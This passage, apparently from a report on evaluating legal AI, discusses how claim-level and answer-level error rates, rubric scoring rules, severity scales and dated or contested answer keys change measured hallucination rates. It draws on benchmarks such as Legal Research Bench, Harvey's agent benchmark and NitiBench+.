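The formula also explains why the ordinary rates are so low. In the GDPR answers from BM25 with GPT-5, the answer key supported only 49.6% of the claims. Retrieved passages supported another 48.9%, leaving the 1.5% counted as errors. An evaluator who accepted only the answer key would have reported a claim-level error rate of about 50%, which is much too harsh because no key lists every true statement. However, accepting support from any retrieved passage is lenient towards claims that misapply a real rule.

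Another problem with the strict rates is that the software is bad at recognising contradictions. Das and colleagues tested it on claims that their expert had labelled. Their precision and recall figures imply that it marked about 38 GDPR claims as contradicted, but that only one of them was, and that it missed six real contradictions. On the civil code, roughly 8 of the 33 claims it marked as contradicted really were. Many of the answers counted in the 10.7% may therefore contain no contradiction.

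Claims flagged as unsupported also need a second look, because the flags can be too harsh, as they were in *CanLegalRAGBench*. At least 20% of claims in that study had no support in the documents, but after checking small samples of them, the researchers estimated the true hallucination rate at between 8% and 29% of all claims.

### False premises and types of user

The main test set has only 13 questions with a false premise. One asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though it has no such requirement. BM25 with GPT-5 answered all 13 without a faulty claim, while BM25 with Mixtral made a faulty claim in its answer to each of the five about the civil code. With so few questions, these results are weak evidence about any one system.

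The expert's 142 questions include many more with false premises. On the GDPR, all six systems had their highest answer-level rates on the false-premise questions, from 11.5% for E5 with GPT-4 to 53.9% for BM25 with Llama. On the civil code, the pattern was mixed. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the first 13, but about 31% of its answers to the new false-premise questions on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code contained a faulty claim. Das and colleagues say that the new questions confirm their main results. However, the overall rate for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, so the results seem to depend heavily on who writes the questions.

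They also conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly difficult. GPT-4 wrote the main set of questions as if from citizens, civil officers and legal experts. The conclusion fits some of the weaker systems. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama had a faulty claim in 80% of answers to citizens and 26% of answers to experts. But in 12 of the 16 combinations of system and legal source, the answer-level rate was lower for citizens' questions than for experts' questions. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rates on the GDPR were 0% for citizens, 23.4% for civil officers and 23.1% for experts. Citizens' questions were mostly about simple facts, which may explain their lower rates.

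### How LeMAJ splits an answer

All claim-level rates depend on how someone, or some software, divides the answer. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, based their method on interviews with four lawyers about how they review work. The lawyers described checking an answer piece by piece against the source and then looking for anything missing. LeMAJ does the same for questions about contracts:

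1. A model receives the contract, the question and the answer. An answer key is optional.
2. It divides the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information.
3. It marks a point incorrect if it contains a factual error or a hallucination.
4. It marks a true point irrelevant if it does not help answer the question, and correct if it does.
5. It adds any important point that the answer left out and marks it missing.

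LeMAJ calculates two scores from these labels. Correctness is the number of correct points divided by correct plus incorrect points. Relevance is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Precision is the number of correct points divided by correct plus irrelevant points, and recall is the number of correct points divided by correct plus missing points.

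In one of the paper's examples, an answer about payment terms makes two correct points and one irrelevant point. It omits one point, that the supplier may suspend services if the customer pays late. The answer's correctness is 100%, but its precision and recall are both 67%, so its relevance is also 67%.

Enguehard and colleagues compared the scores with legal experts' scores on two datasets, one from the contract software company Robin AI and one from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. They used Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

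| Score | Robin AI data: LeMAJ / best alternative | LegalBench: LeMAJ / best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.25 |

LeMAJ beat every alternative, but only the 0.70 is high. Models had produced so few errors that the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers and added them to the 150 from LegalBench. Those additions may have raised the figure, because clear mistakes are easier to spot than the subtle ones that models often make.

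Splitting the answers also helped human reviewers agree on correctness. On the 150 LegalBench answers, agreement between two experts rose from 0.77 when they used a five-point scale to 0.88 when they labelled points that LeMAJ had already separated. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54. Dividing an answer helps reviewers see which statement they are judging, but they still have to decide what the reader needed to know.

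### What each unit gets wrong

Deciding how to split an answer into claims takes judgment, and the choice can change the score. The model told the tenant that her landlord must return the deposit "within 30 days of the end of your tenancy, under section 21". If this is one claim, the wrong section makes it incorrect, and the answer's correctness is 0%. If the deadline and the citation are separate claims, correctness is 50%. If the deadline is split again into its length and its starting point, correctness rises to 67%. Counting by whole answer gives one faulty answer in all three cases.

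*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found the same sensitivity in a widely used measure of factual accuracy. On Robin AI's data, human experts produced 2,144 points, including missing ones, and LeMAJ produced 1,964. Differences in splitting caused 34 of the 212 labelling errors the researchers examined.

Splitting an answer into very small claims can also separate a claim from the conditions that made it true. "The landlord has 30 days from the end of the tenancy, unless you left no address" is right, but a checker that sees only the first half may call it false. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested one remedy, which is to check each fragment again alongside the full original claim.

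Claims that something does not exist cause a different problem. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim-by-claim check of an answer about whether a marketing agreement covers ownership of intellectual property. The checker rejected only one of the six claims, that the agreement does not address ownership, because the clause cited for it was about revenue sharing. No single clause can prove that a contract lacks another clause, so someone would have to read the whole agreement to know whether the claim was wrong.

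The rejected claim was also the only one that answered the question. Counting claims equally would give this answer an error rate of one in six, even if the other five were useless to the reader. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) therefore gives more weight to the claims that matter most to the question.

Claim-level rates handle omissions even worse, because a missing statement is not a claim in the answer. Experts labeled only 24 of the 1,287 points in the answers in Robin AI's data as incorrect, or 1.9%. But the answers left out 857 points, nearly as many as the 901 that were correct and relevant. To count omissions, an evaluator needs a separate measure, such as LeMAJ's recall, or a rubric, whose criteria can replace claims as the unit.

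Padding, like the sentence about smoke alarms, makes a claim-level rate look better. *Core* (2024) points out that a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by writing "Biden is a human" ten times. LeMAJ's correctness score prevents this by leaving out irrelevant points, but a model could still raise its score by repeating a relevant one.

Answer-level rates instead favour short answers. If the evaluator ignores omissions, a company could lower its tool's error rate just by shortening the answers.

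### Which unit to use

The answer-level error rate is the better guide for someone who will act on an answer without checking it, provided that the rate includes harmful omissions. The tenant makes one decision based on the whole answer, so an error can lead her to the wrong decision even if most of the sentences are true.

Counting errors by claim is more useful to developers, because it shows where in an answer a system goes wrong and whether a change to the search or the model has helped. It also tells a lawyer who intends to verify everything roughly how many claims they will check for each faulty one they find. With BM25 and GPT-5 on the GDPR, that would be about 52.

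When tools give answers of very different lengths, evaluators should report the error rate per claim, the error rate per answer and the average number of claims per answer, and should not average the two rates together. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, counted claims for legal questions and whole responses for programming ones, because a line of code can look invented when checked alone. That was sensible, but their overall average mixes the two kinds of rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, it includes a rate of 33.0% for legal claims and 29.0% for programming responses. These rates are not comparable, because if 33% of claims are faulty and faults are independent, 86% of answers with five claims contain at least one faulty claim.

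The same study checked at most five claims per response to save money. Sampling can estimate the share of claims that are wrong, but it understates the share of answers that contain an error, because it misses some errors. If one claim in an 18-claim answer is false, a random sample of five will include it only 28% of the time. An evaluator who wants an answer-level rate has to check every claim that matters. They can then publish the counts for each answer so that readers can calculate either rate.

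## Ranking errors by severity and setting a pass mark

An answer-level error rate depends on how serious a fault must be to fail the whole answer. If any fault is enough, a page of sound advice fails because of one wrong year, but if only a wrong conclusion is enough, an answer that cites no sources can pass. The evaluator also has to decide whether small faults add up to a large one, and whether good work can make up for a bad mistake.

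### Five ways to combine faults

The simplest method is a plain average, the share of criteria the answer meets. It weights every criterion equally and lets good points offset bad ones.

A weighted score works the same way but gives more points for more important criteria. If the central conclusion is worth three points, an answer can still make up for getting it wrong by meeting three one-point criteria. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of four AI products on 200 legal research questions, accuracy made up half of the score and the rest came from authoritativeness and appropriateness. An answer that got the law wrong could in principle have earned 50%.

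Both averages only measure whether the required points are present, so they cannot penalise a false statement that the rubric's author did not foresee. Deductions can penalise such statements. Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, which includes a rubric for answers to the public's legal questions, has negative criteria as well as positive ones. With deductions, the evaluator has to decide how many points each fault loses, and a long answer may still earn enough points to offset the deduction for a dangerous fault.

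The evaluator lists in advance the faults that fail an answer outright, and adds up points only for answers without those faults. Under all-pass scoring, the strictest version of this approach, an answer fails if it misses any criterion. This makes sense only if a correct answer must meet every criterion in the rubric.

Suppose the rubric for the tenant's question awards three points for the 30-day deadline, two for the forwarding-address exception and one for citing section 12. An answer loses a point for each false statement or bad citation, and any fault that would lead the tenant to take the wrong next step disqualifies it. The table applies the five methods to the answer from the earlier sections and to two others.

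| Answer | Plain average | Weighted | With deductions | With a disqualifying fault | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, no exception, cites section 21 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 0% | Fail |
| 30 days, exception, no citation | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% | Fail |
| 60 days, exception, cites section 12 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 0% | Fail |

A plain average gives the uncited answer the same score as the one that would make the tenant wait a month too long. All-pass scoring gives all three answers the same result. Disqualifying any answer with a wrong next step singles out the one she could safely follow, but only because someone decided beforehand what counts as a wrong next step.

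### Legal Research Bench

Vals AI, a company in San Francisco, also built *Legal Research Bench*, which reports both weighted and all-pass scores. Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions on eight areas of American law. The rubrics average 9.4 criteria, with a maximum of 31. The attorneys included a criterion only if a correct answer had to meet it, and weighted each criterion from one to three points. Every rubric has at least one three-point criterion for the central legal conclusion.

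An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites is valid and leads to the authority named. The main score therefore combines an all-pass rule with a disqualifying fault, a bad citation, and the weights affect only the secondary score. Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The table shows the nine with the highest all-pass scores.

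| Model | All-pass score (rank) | Weighted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% (1) | 85.4% (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% (2) | 83.4% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% (3) | 85.6% (1) |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% (4) | 82.7% (5) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% (5) | 83.2% (4) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% (6) | 80.1% (7) |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% (7) | 76.8% (9) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% (8) | 78.4% (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% (9) | 80.9% (6) |

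Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves from third place to first under weighted scoring, although its lead over Opus is too small to mean much. The reversal between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 is larger. DeepSeek earned about four percentage points more of the available credit, but its pass rate was about four points lower. It probably lost a little credit on many answers, while GLM-5.1 lost more credit on fewer answers. DeepSeek may also have failed the source check more often.

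Averaged over all thirteen models, 72.8% of answers failed. About 41% of the failures (29.5% of all answers) missed at least one three-point criterion. Another 4.3% of all answers met every criterion and failed only on sources. More than half of the failures (about 39% of all answers) missed only criteria worth one or two points.

The error rate therefore depends heavily on the pass mark. An evaluator who failed only the answers that missed a three-point criterion would report an error rate of 29.5%. One who dropped the source check but kept the other criteria would report 68.5%. On the weighted score, the models lost 21% of the available points. Drozdov and colleagues argue that the lower-weight misses are often substantive too, because those criteria require a specific statute, controlling authority or interpretation. That is a good reason not to ignore them, but a missing statute does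 not always change the advice.

All-pass scores also depend on how much the rubric's author considers essential. The average pass rate was 41.8% on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% on those with thirteen or more. Longer rubrics may belong to harder questions, so length alone may not explain the difference. But adding a requirement can lower the pass rate and never raise it. Splitting a criterion in two should not change an all-pass score, since the answer needs both halves either way, although it gives the grader one more chance to make a mistake. Splitting does distort a plain average, because it doubles the criterion's influence on the score.

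Every model had a lower pass rate on questions that required reconciling several authorities or conflicting ones. Rubric length does not explain this, because the rubrics for those questions were slightly shorter than the rest, at 9.0 criteria against 9.5. Questions about whether courts agreed with one another were the hardest, with a pass rate of 17.9%. Pass rates were close to the overall 27.2% for questions about resolving conflicting precedent (25.6%, though there were only 25 of these) and about whether a rule was still good law (28.7%).

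Pass rates varied more across areas of law. Health law had the highest and family law the lowest. Administrative and regulatory law had a pass rate of 32.2%, and most other areas were in the low to mid 20s. Even the best model in family law passed only 24.4% of the questions in that area.

Newer models do better. The live leaderboard of Drozdov and colleagues uses 208 of the questions, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.8%. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8%, passing 116 questions, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had each passed 115. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 10 of the 22 family-law questions, and six other models reached 80% in health law.

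### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, adopted the all-pass rule for longer work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, about 60 per task. The model receives a folder of client documents and a short instruction, like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. It has to produce something a partner could review, such as a memo.

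In one task, a client wants to buy a software company for $458 million. The model must find the contracts with change-of-control clauses, which can let the other side end or alter a contract when the company is sold. The rubric has 57 criteria for nine issues hidden in the documents. The criteria cover the facts, the severity of each risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. Elsewhere in the benchmark, criteria also cover formatting choices. A model fails the task if it misses any criterion.

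With so many criteria, a model can meet nearly all of them and still fail most tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, averaging the pass rates from two model judges. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on 19 November 2026, met 96.3% of criteria but passed only 27.1% of tasks. If the private tasks also have about 60 criteria each, it missed just over two per task on average. If those misses were independent, only about 10% of tasks would have none, so the misses must cluster in some tasks.

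Here too, the models ranked differently by criteria met than by tasks passed. Muse Ember ranked fifth by share of criteria met, at 95.5%, but tied for second by share of tasks passed, at 25.0%. Wonder Full ranked second by criteria and fifth by tasks.

A faulty rubric distorts scores far more under all-pass scoring than when a model is scored by the share of criteria it meets. Before these runs, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. If each was in a different task, they had made 14% of the 120 tasks impossible to pass, but they would have lowered a model's share of criteria met by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

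All-pass scoring can also be too lenient, because a rubric of required points does not cover anything else the model writes. On *Legal Research Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, more than four times the average length of the attorneys' reference answers. A false statement in the extra text would not stop an answer from passing unless it conflicted with a criterion or came with a bad link.

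Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* scores a task zero if the work contains a single material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. Judges check each piece of work against the client documents and classify each hallucination as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a substantive point, while a minor one is a real error that is unlikely to affect the legal interpretation.

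This changes which model looks best. Among the fifteen leading configurations, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria, 96.0%, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and ranked tenth, with a score of 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 met fewer criteria, 94.4%, but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations and ranked first, with a score of 20.8%. Avoiding hallucinations was not enough for a high score. GPT-6.2 Astra at its medium setting had an equally low hallucination rate but met only 90.5% of the criteria and scored 8.1%.

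### Whether a partly correct answer has partial value

Drozdov and colleagues justify all-pass scoring by arguing that in legal research "partial correctness does not translate to partial value". Grupen and colleagues make the same point about the acquisition memo. A memo that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the deal closes.

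The tenant's case supports them, because the exception missing from the answer reverses the advice if she left no address. Vals AI adds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound. The tenant might be suspicious of an answer that gave her 300 days, but not of one that gave her 30.

Some failed answers are more useful than others. On the question about the leased refrigerated trailers, Claude Opus 4.8 missed one of the twelve criteria and cited eight authorities, all valid. Kimi K2.6 met all twelve criteria but cited nothing. Grok 4.3 earned 76% of the points without searching the database of court opinions. All three answers failed. A lawyer who intended to check the draft anyway would much prefer Claude's, because most of the research is done and the lawyer can open each source.

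The attorneys' own weights also count against the claim that incomplete answers have no value. If that were true, there would be no reason to give one criterion three points and another only one. According to Blockchain.News, Harvey found in its tests of research tasks that answers became unhelpful once they met less than 60% of the required criteria, which suggests that many answers above that line were useful without being complete.

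A lawyer who checks an answer is more likely to catch a bad citation than an omission. If the answer wrongly cites section 21, she can open it, see that it concerns rent increases and look for the right section. But nothing in the text prompts her to look for an exception that the answer leaves out. Drozdov and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their two scores to missing elements.

The claim holds for someone who will act on the answer without checking it, and for any answer with a gap that changes the conclusion, but it is too strong as a general rule. The all-pass score estimates how often a user could rely on an answer as it stands. The weighted score better indicates how much of the work is done, though it doesn't measure how long a lawyer would need to finish it. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, but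 still gives a score of zero for any material hallucination.

### Cardinal errors and follow-on errors

Law examiners often mark scripts that earn many points but contain a cardinal error, which is a mistake serious enough to fail the script whatever else the candidate got right.

A Polish study by Karp and colleagues, which Nagl describes, shows how high a failing answer can score when a grader misses such errors or gives them too little weight. The researchers had language models write three judgments for the exam that selects members of Poland's public procurement appeals board. The official committee failed all three for cardinal errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. A language model that graded them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90.

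Three judgments are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the gap is far larger than ordinary disagreement about marks. The judge may have missed the errors, which would call for a better judge, or it may have detected them and taken off only a few points, which would call for a better rule. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether a rule naming the cardinal errors would have changed the judge's marks.

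Thomson Reuters (2026) makes a related objection to scores built only from yes-or-no criteria. Such scores may not show when an answer names the right doctrine but applies it wrongly, or cites a real case that does not support the point. The company sells legal research tools and has an interest in how people test them, but vague criteria do create this problem. For example, an answer that gets the exception backwards would meet the criterion "Mentions the forwarding address" but not "States that the 30 days start when the tenant sends an address."

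Examiners disagree about which mistakes are cardinal, so Nagl recommends defining them in the rubric before grading starts. The grader can then subtract points for a cardinal mistake or cap the grade. A cap is safer, because a deduction large enough to fail a mediocre answer may not fail an otherwise excellent one.

Follow-on errors raise the opposite problem, which is penalizing one mistake too many times. Suppose the tenant left an address, her tenancy ended on 1 May, and the model's answer gives the landlord's deadline as 60 days. The answer then gives 30 June as the due date for the money and includes advice not to complain before then. The correct date is 31 May, so the date and the advice are both wrong, but they follow correctly from the wrong deadline. A rubric with separate criteria for the rule, the date and the advice would take off points three times for one mistake.

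German courts forbid examiners to count an error twice in this way, although examiners may decide how much weight its consequences carry. If the model had counted 60 days from 1 May and arrived at 15 July, that would be a new mistake, and the grader should count it separately.

Counting one error several times distorts the measurement. In Harvey's acquisition task, each of the nine issues has between four and nine criteria. A model that overlooks one clause could therefore fail as many as nine criteria, and would then meet the same share as a model that failed nine through unrelated mistakes across the memo. All-pass scoring avoids double counting because a single missed criterion fails the task, but it also cannot distinguish the two memos.

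The grader can avoid double counting by tracing each chain of errors back to the first mistake, recording only that mistake, and rating its severity by the final consequence. If the wrong deadline leads the tenant to wait an extra month, the grader records one error and rates it by the month's delay. This takes judgment, and Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on follow-on errors.

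### How severity depends on the reader

The same error can be trivial for one reader and serious for another. Suppose an answer says that a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy, when the law allows longer. A landlord who relies on it may pay a little early, while a tenant may expect the money before it is due.

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. They used 252 scenarios involving the law of six American states, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific local service, such as a legal-aid group or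 a court's self-help centre. Most usually offered a national directory instead.

A lawyer researching a point of law would hardly notice that fault. For someone without a lawyer, a name and a telephone number may be more useful than the explanation, and nobody else is likely to correct the answer. According to EconoTimes, a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans had no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

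Vals AI required a model to meet 80% of the criteria to count as a dependable first contact. None of the 23 models did, though the best, Qwen 3.8 Max, met 76.4%. Some models would have passed if the test had covered only explanations, so the result depended on the choice of tasks as much as on the pass mark.

Applying the pass mark to an average also has a weakness, because a model could reach 80% by helping four people perfectly and giving the fifth nothing of use. People who cannot check the advice would learn more from a pass mark set for each answer and a count of how many answers reach it.

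To judge severity, graders need to know who is asking. In Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), the 262 questions come from seven personas, or types of user. An evaluator can get much of the same benefit by adding to each question a sentence on who will read the answer and whether anyone will check it.

### A four-level severity scale

The scale below turns these considerations into four questions. The grader first decides who the reader is, then asks the questions in order and stops at the first yes.

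| Level | Test | Example for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Critical | Could following the answer cost the reader money, a right or their freedom, with little chance of getting it back? | It says the landlord may keep the deposit because she left no address, so she gives up her claim. |
| 3. Serious | Would the fault change the conclusion or what the reader does next? | It leaves out the forwarding-address exception. |
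| 2. Moderate | Would the reader have to do more research to use or defend the answer? | It cites section 21 instead of section 12. |
| 1. Minor | Is anything else wrong? | It gives the wrong year for the Act. |

Level 4 is close to the examiners' cardinal error, and levels 3 and 4 together roughly match what Artificial Analysis calls material. The separate level for critical faults is useful because an evaluator may want to treat the loss of the whole deposit differently from a month's delay, even though both are material.

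An error's severity also depends on the law. The missing exception is serious rather than critical in Westmark because the tenant can still send her address when she discovers the problem. If tenants there lost their deposits for not sending an address within six months, the same omission would be critical.

An answer takes the level of its worst fault. The original answer to the tenant gives the wrong section (a moderate fault) and leaves out the exception (a serious one), so it is at level 3. The table shows the results of applying three pass marks to this answer and four others.

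| Answer | Worst fault | Fail at level 4 only | Fail at level 3 or above | Fail at level 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, but with the wrong year for the Act | 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 30 days, exception, no citation | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 30 days, no exception, cites section 21 | 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 60 days, exception, cites section 12 | 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Landlord may keep the deposit | 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

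A test made up of these five answers would have an error rate of 20%, 60% or 80%, depending on the pass mark. The pass mark that gives 60% suits the tenant, because she can act safely on the uncited answer but not on the three below it. For a research tool sold to lawyers, it makes more sense to fail answers at level 2 as well. Failing only answers with critical faults is too lenient for an overall error rate, though a company might use that rate to decide whether a product is too dangerous to release.

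Grading an answer only by its worst fault ignores how many moderate faults it has. A memo with ten wrong citations may take longer to repair than to rewrite, yet it would get the same severity level as a memo with one. An evaluator could fail any answer with, say, three or more moderate faults, as long as they set that rule before grading begins.

Evaluators should publish how many answers fall at each severity level, whatever pass mark they choose, so that a legal-aid group and a law firm can each apply their own.

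## Writing the answer key for contested, local and changing law

A grader who judges the severity of every fault correctly can still fail a good answer if the answer key is wrong. Suppose an evaluator wrote the key for the tenant's question in December, when Westmark gave landlords 30 days to return a deposit, and the legislature cut the period to 14 days in January. A grader using that key would now fail a model that gives the new deadline and pass one that gives the old deadline.

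### Where answer keys come from

A lawyer writing an answer key normally sets the facts, the place and the date, researches the law, writes a model solution and decides which points an answer must contain. Ideally, another lawyer then checks the key before anyone uses it to grade a model.

Evaluators can also take answers from an official source. *NitiBench+*, the Thai test, draws its 1,670 cases from the decisions of three courts. One model screened the decisions, another extracted the facts, verdicts and reasoning, and human annotators compared every item with the original ruling. To test models on South Korea's fire-safety rules, *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 questions from a government petition portal, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies. A court or an agency has more authority than a lawyer hired to write a key, but its answer still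 reflects the law on a particular date.

A key can be wrong in at least four ways, and each remedy has a cost.

| Fault | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law changed | The key says 30 days, but the period is now 14 | Date each question and recheck its key | Someone has to follow amendments |
| The question leaves the place open | The author assumed Westmark law and the model assumed a neighbouring state's | Name the jurisdiction | The test no longer shows whether a model notices the gap |
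| The author missed an authority | A court held last year that an email address counts as a forwarding address | Have a second lawyer research the question | Up to twice the research time |
| There are two good answers | Courts disagree about email addresses | Accept several paths and give credit for the argument | Longer rubrics and more skilled graders |

A second lawyer is most likely to find a missed authority by answering the question before reading the key. Nagl cites research showing that seeing an earlier grade influences the grade an examiner gives, and a persuasive key could influence a reviewer in the same way. Having a second lawyer answer each question is expensive, since each one in *Legal Research Bench* already took about four hours of attorney time.

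The evaluator can save work by reviewing only the questions on which several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Models can share a mistake, so their agreement is only a reason to recheck the key. The evaluator should also recheck some answers that passed, because rechecking only the failures can lower the error rate but never raise it, even if as many answers were wrongly passed as wrongly failed. When a check finds a fault in the key, Nagl recommends issuing a new version and regrading every answer the change affects.

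### Dates and places

*NitiBench+* shows how quickly answer keys can go out of date. Its researchers checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. Some of those decisions are decades old, so the researchers' previous benchmark is a better guide to the short term. They wrote its 3,729 questions on the civil and commercial code using the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations were out of date, including one to the section on the minimum age for marriage. This share is small but will grow, and it matters more as models improve. If a model makes almost no mistakes, errors in the key could account for much of its measured error rate.

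One of the Thai cases shows why a question needs a date. A woman with social insurance died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies today's statute will get this case wrong by allowing the sister's claim, although the same answer would be right for a death this year.

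To measure the effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections each court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. Three model judges then scored the answers out of ten. When the law had been amended, scores were 0.25 points lower on average with the current text. When it had been repealed, so that there was no current text to provide, they were 0.79 points lower. The drop on amended law came entirely from the 428 cases in which the amendment changed the relevant rule, where it averaged 0.45 points. In the other 331 cases, only the wording had changed and scores did not fall.

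These losses are modest, and many evaluators would miss them. On amended law, the share of answers that reached the court's verdict fell only from 59.2% to 57.6%, because most of the damage was to the reasoning. Checking section numbers would also not reveal much, since an amended section usually keeps its number. The researchers also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only ten gave a full date for every item, nine recorded which version of a statute the key relied on, and none graded models on the version.

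An evaluator can avoid old law by choosing only recent questions, but that may leave few. The same researchers tried this with tax rulings and ended up with 50 questions. For *NitiBench+* they instead assembled 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 statute sections, which is far more work than most evaluators can do. A reasonable compromise is to put a date in each question, save a copy of every source the key cites, and set a day for rechecking it. The key should also include any change the legislature has already passed, because a tenant who asks in December but moves out in February needs the 14-day rule.

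When a question names a place, it should also be as specific as the rule requires. Naming Westmark is not enough if the tenant's city has its own deadline. But a test in which every question names the jurisdiction would miss a common cause of bad advice, because real users often forget to say where they live. Some questions should therefore leave the place out on purpose. The key for these should accept an answer that asks where the tenant lives, or one that states which law it assumes and warns her that other states differ.

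### Defensible answers and the German rule

Competent lawyers can disagree about the same law on the same day, and specifying the date and place does not resolve such a disagreement. Suppose the tenant gave her landlord an email address but no postal address. One Westmark court has held that this counts as a forwarding address, another has held that it does not, and no higher court has ruled. An answer key that accepts only the first view would mark a model wrong for giving an answer that a court has adopted.

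German examination law has a principle for such cases, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out on 17 April 1991 (1 BvR 419/81 and 213/83). Law exams there control access to a profession, so marking them affects candidates' constitutional freedom of occupation. According to a later ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2020), Bavaria's legal database, examiners must not in principle mark correct answers and usable solutions as wrong, or fail a candidate because of them. If a question leaves room for different views, the examiner has some freedom in assessing the answer but must also allow the candidate some freedom in answering.

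In a note on examination law, Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2018), the office that represents Bavaria in administrative courts, cites a second decision of the same day (1 BvR 1529/84 and 138/87) and distinguishes disputes about the subject itself from judgments that only an examiner can make. According to Nagl, courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they mostly leave it to the examiner to judge how persuasive or well organised the answer was. To be protected, a solution must be defensible and the candidate must argue it consistently, with weighty reasons. Even a protected solution may earn fewer points if it is weakly argued.

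No such right protects a language model, but the reasoning still applies to an evaluation. Failing a defensible answer measures how often the model agrees with the author of the key, which is different from how well it knows the law. However, the tenant needs something that an examiner does not. An examiner already knows that the courts disagree, while a tenant who reads only one side may think the matter is settled. An answer to her should therefore meet four criteria:

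- It says that the deadline depends on whether an email address counts as a forwarding address.
- It says that the courts disagree.
- It gives a good reason for the view it takes, or explains both views.
- Its advice fits that reasoning and includes sending a postal address now, which is safe on either view.

None of these requires a particular result. They are harder to grade than "States that an email address counts" because the grader has to decide whether the reason is a good one. There also has to be a limit on which views count as defensible. If Westmark's highest court had rejected one of the views, an answer should not present it as still open.

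Different views can also lead to answers of different lengths, which makes the points hard to compare. Nagl gives an example in which the first question is worth four points and the second, worth six, arises only on one view of the first. In the tenant's case, an answer that accepts the email address might have to work out what she can do about a late payment, while one that rejects it would not. Marking both answers out of ten penalizes the second for skipping a step it did not need, but marking the second out of four could give it full marks for less work. Nagl recommends giving each path its own steps, with comparable opportunities to earn points, and referring any path the author did not foresee to a human examiner. He found no automatic grader that had been tested on alternative solutions.

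An answer key taken from a court decision can still cover contested law. In *NitiBench+*, 511 of the 4,071 sub-questions concern points on which the higher court disagreed with the court below. A model that reaches a different verdict from the higher court can earn at most four points out of ten, however well it argues. This cap is fair if the benchmark tests whether a model can predict the ruling, but less fair if it tests whether the model could have given a lawyer sound advice the day before the ruling.

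### Where the key is silent

Even when everyone agrees about the law, an answer key may not specify how many marks to deduct for a particular gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three certified Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 exam answers. The examiners had written the three questions and the model solutions, and they marked out of ten under the Bar Council's official regulation.

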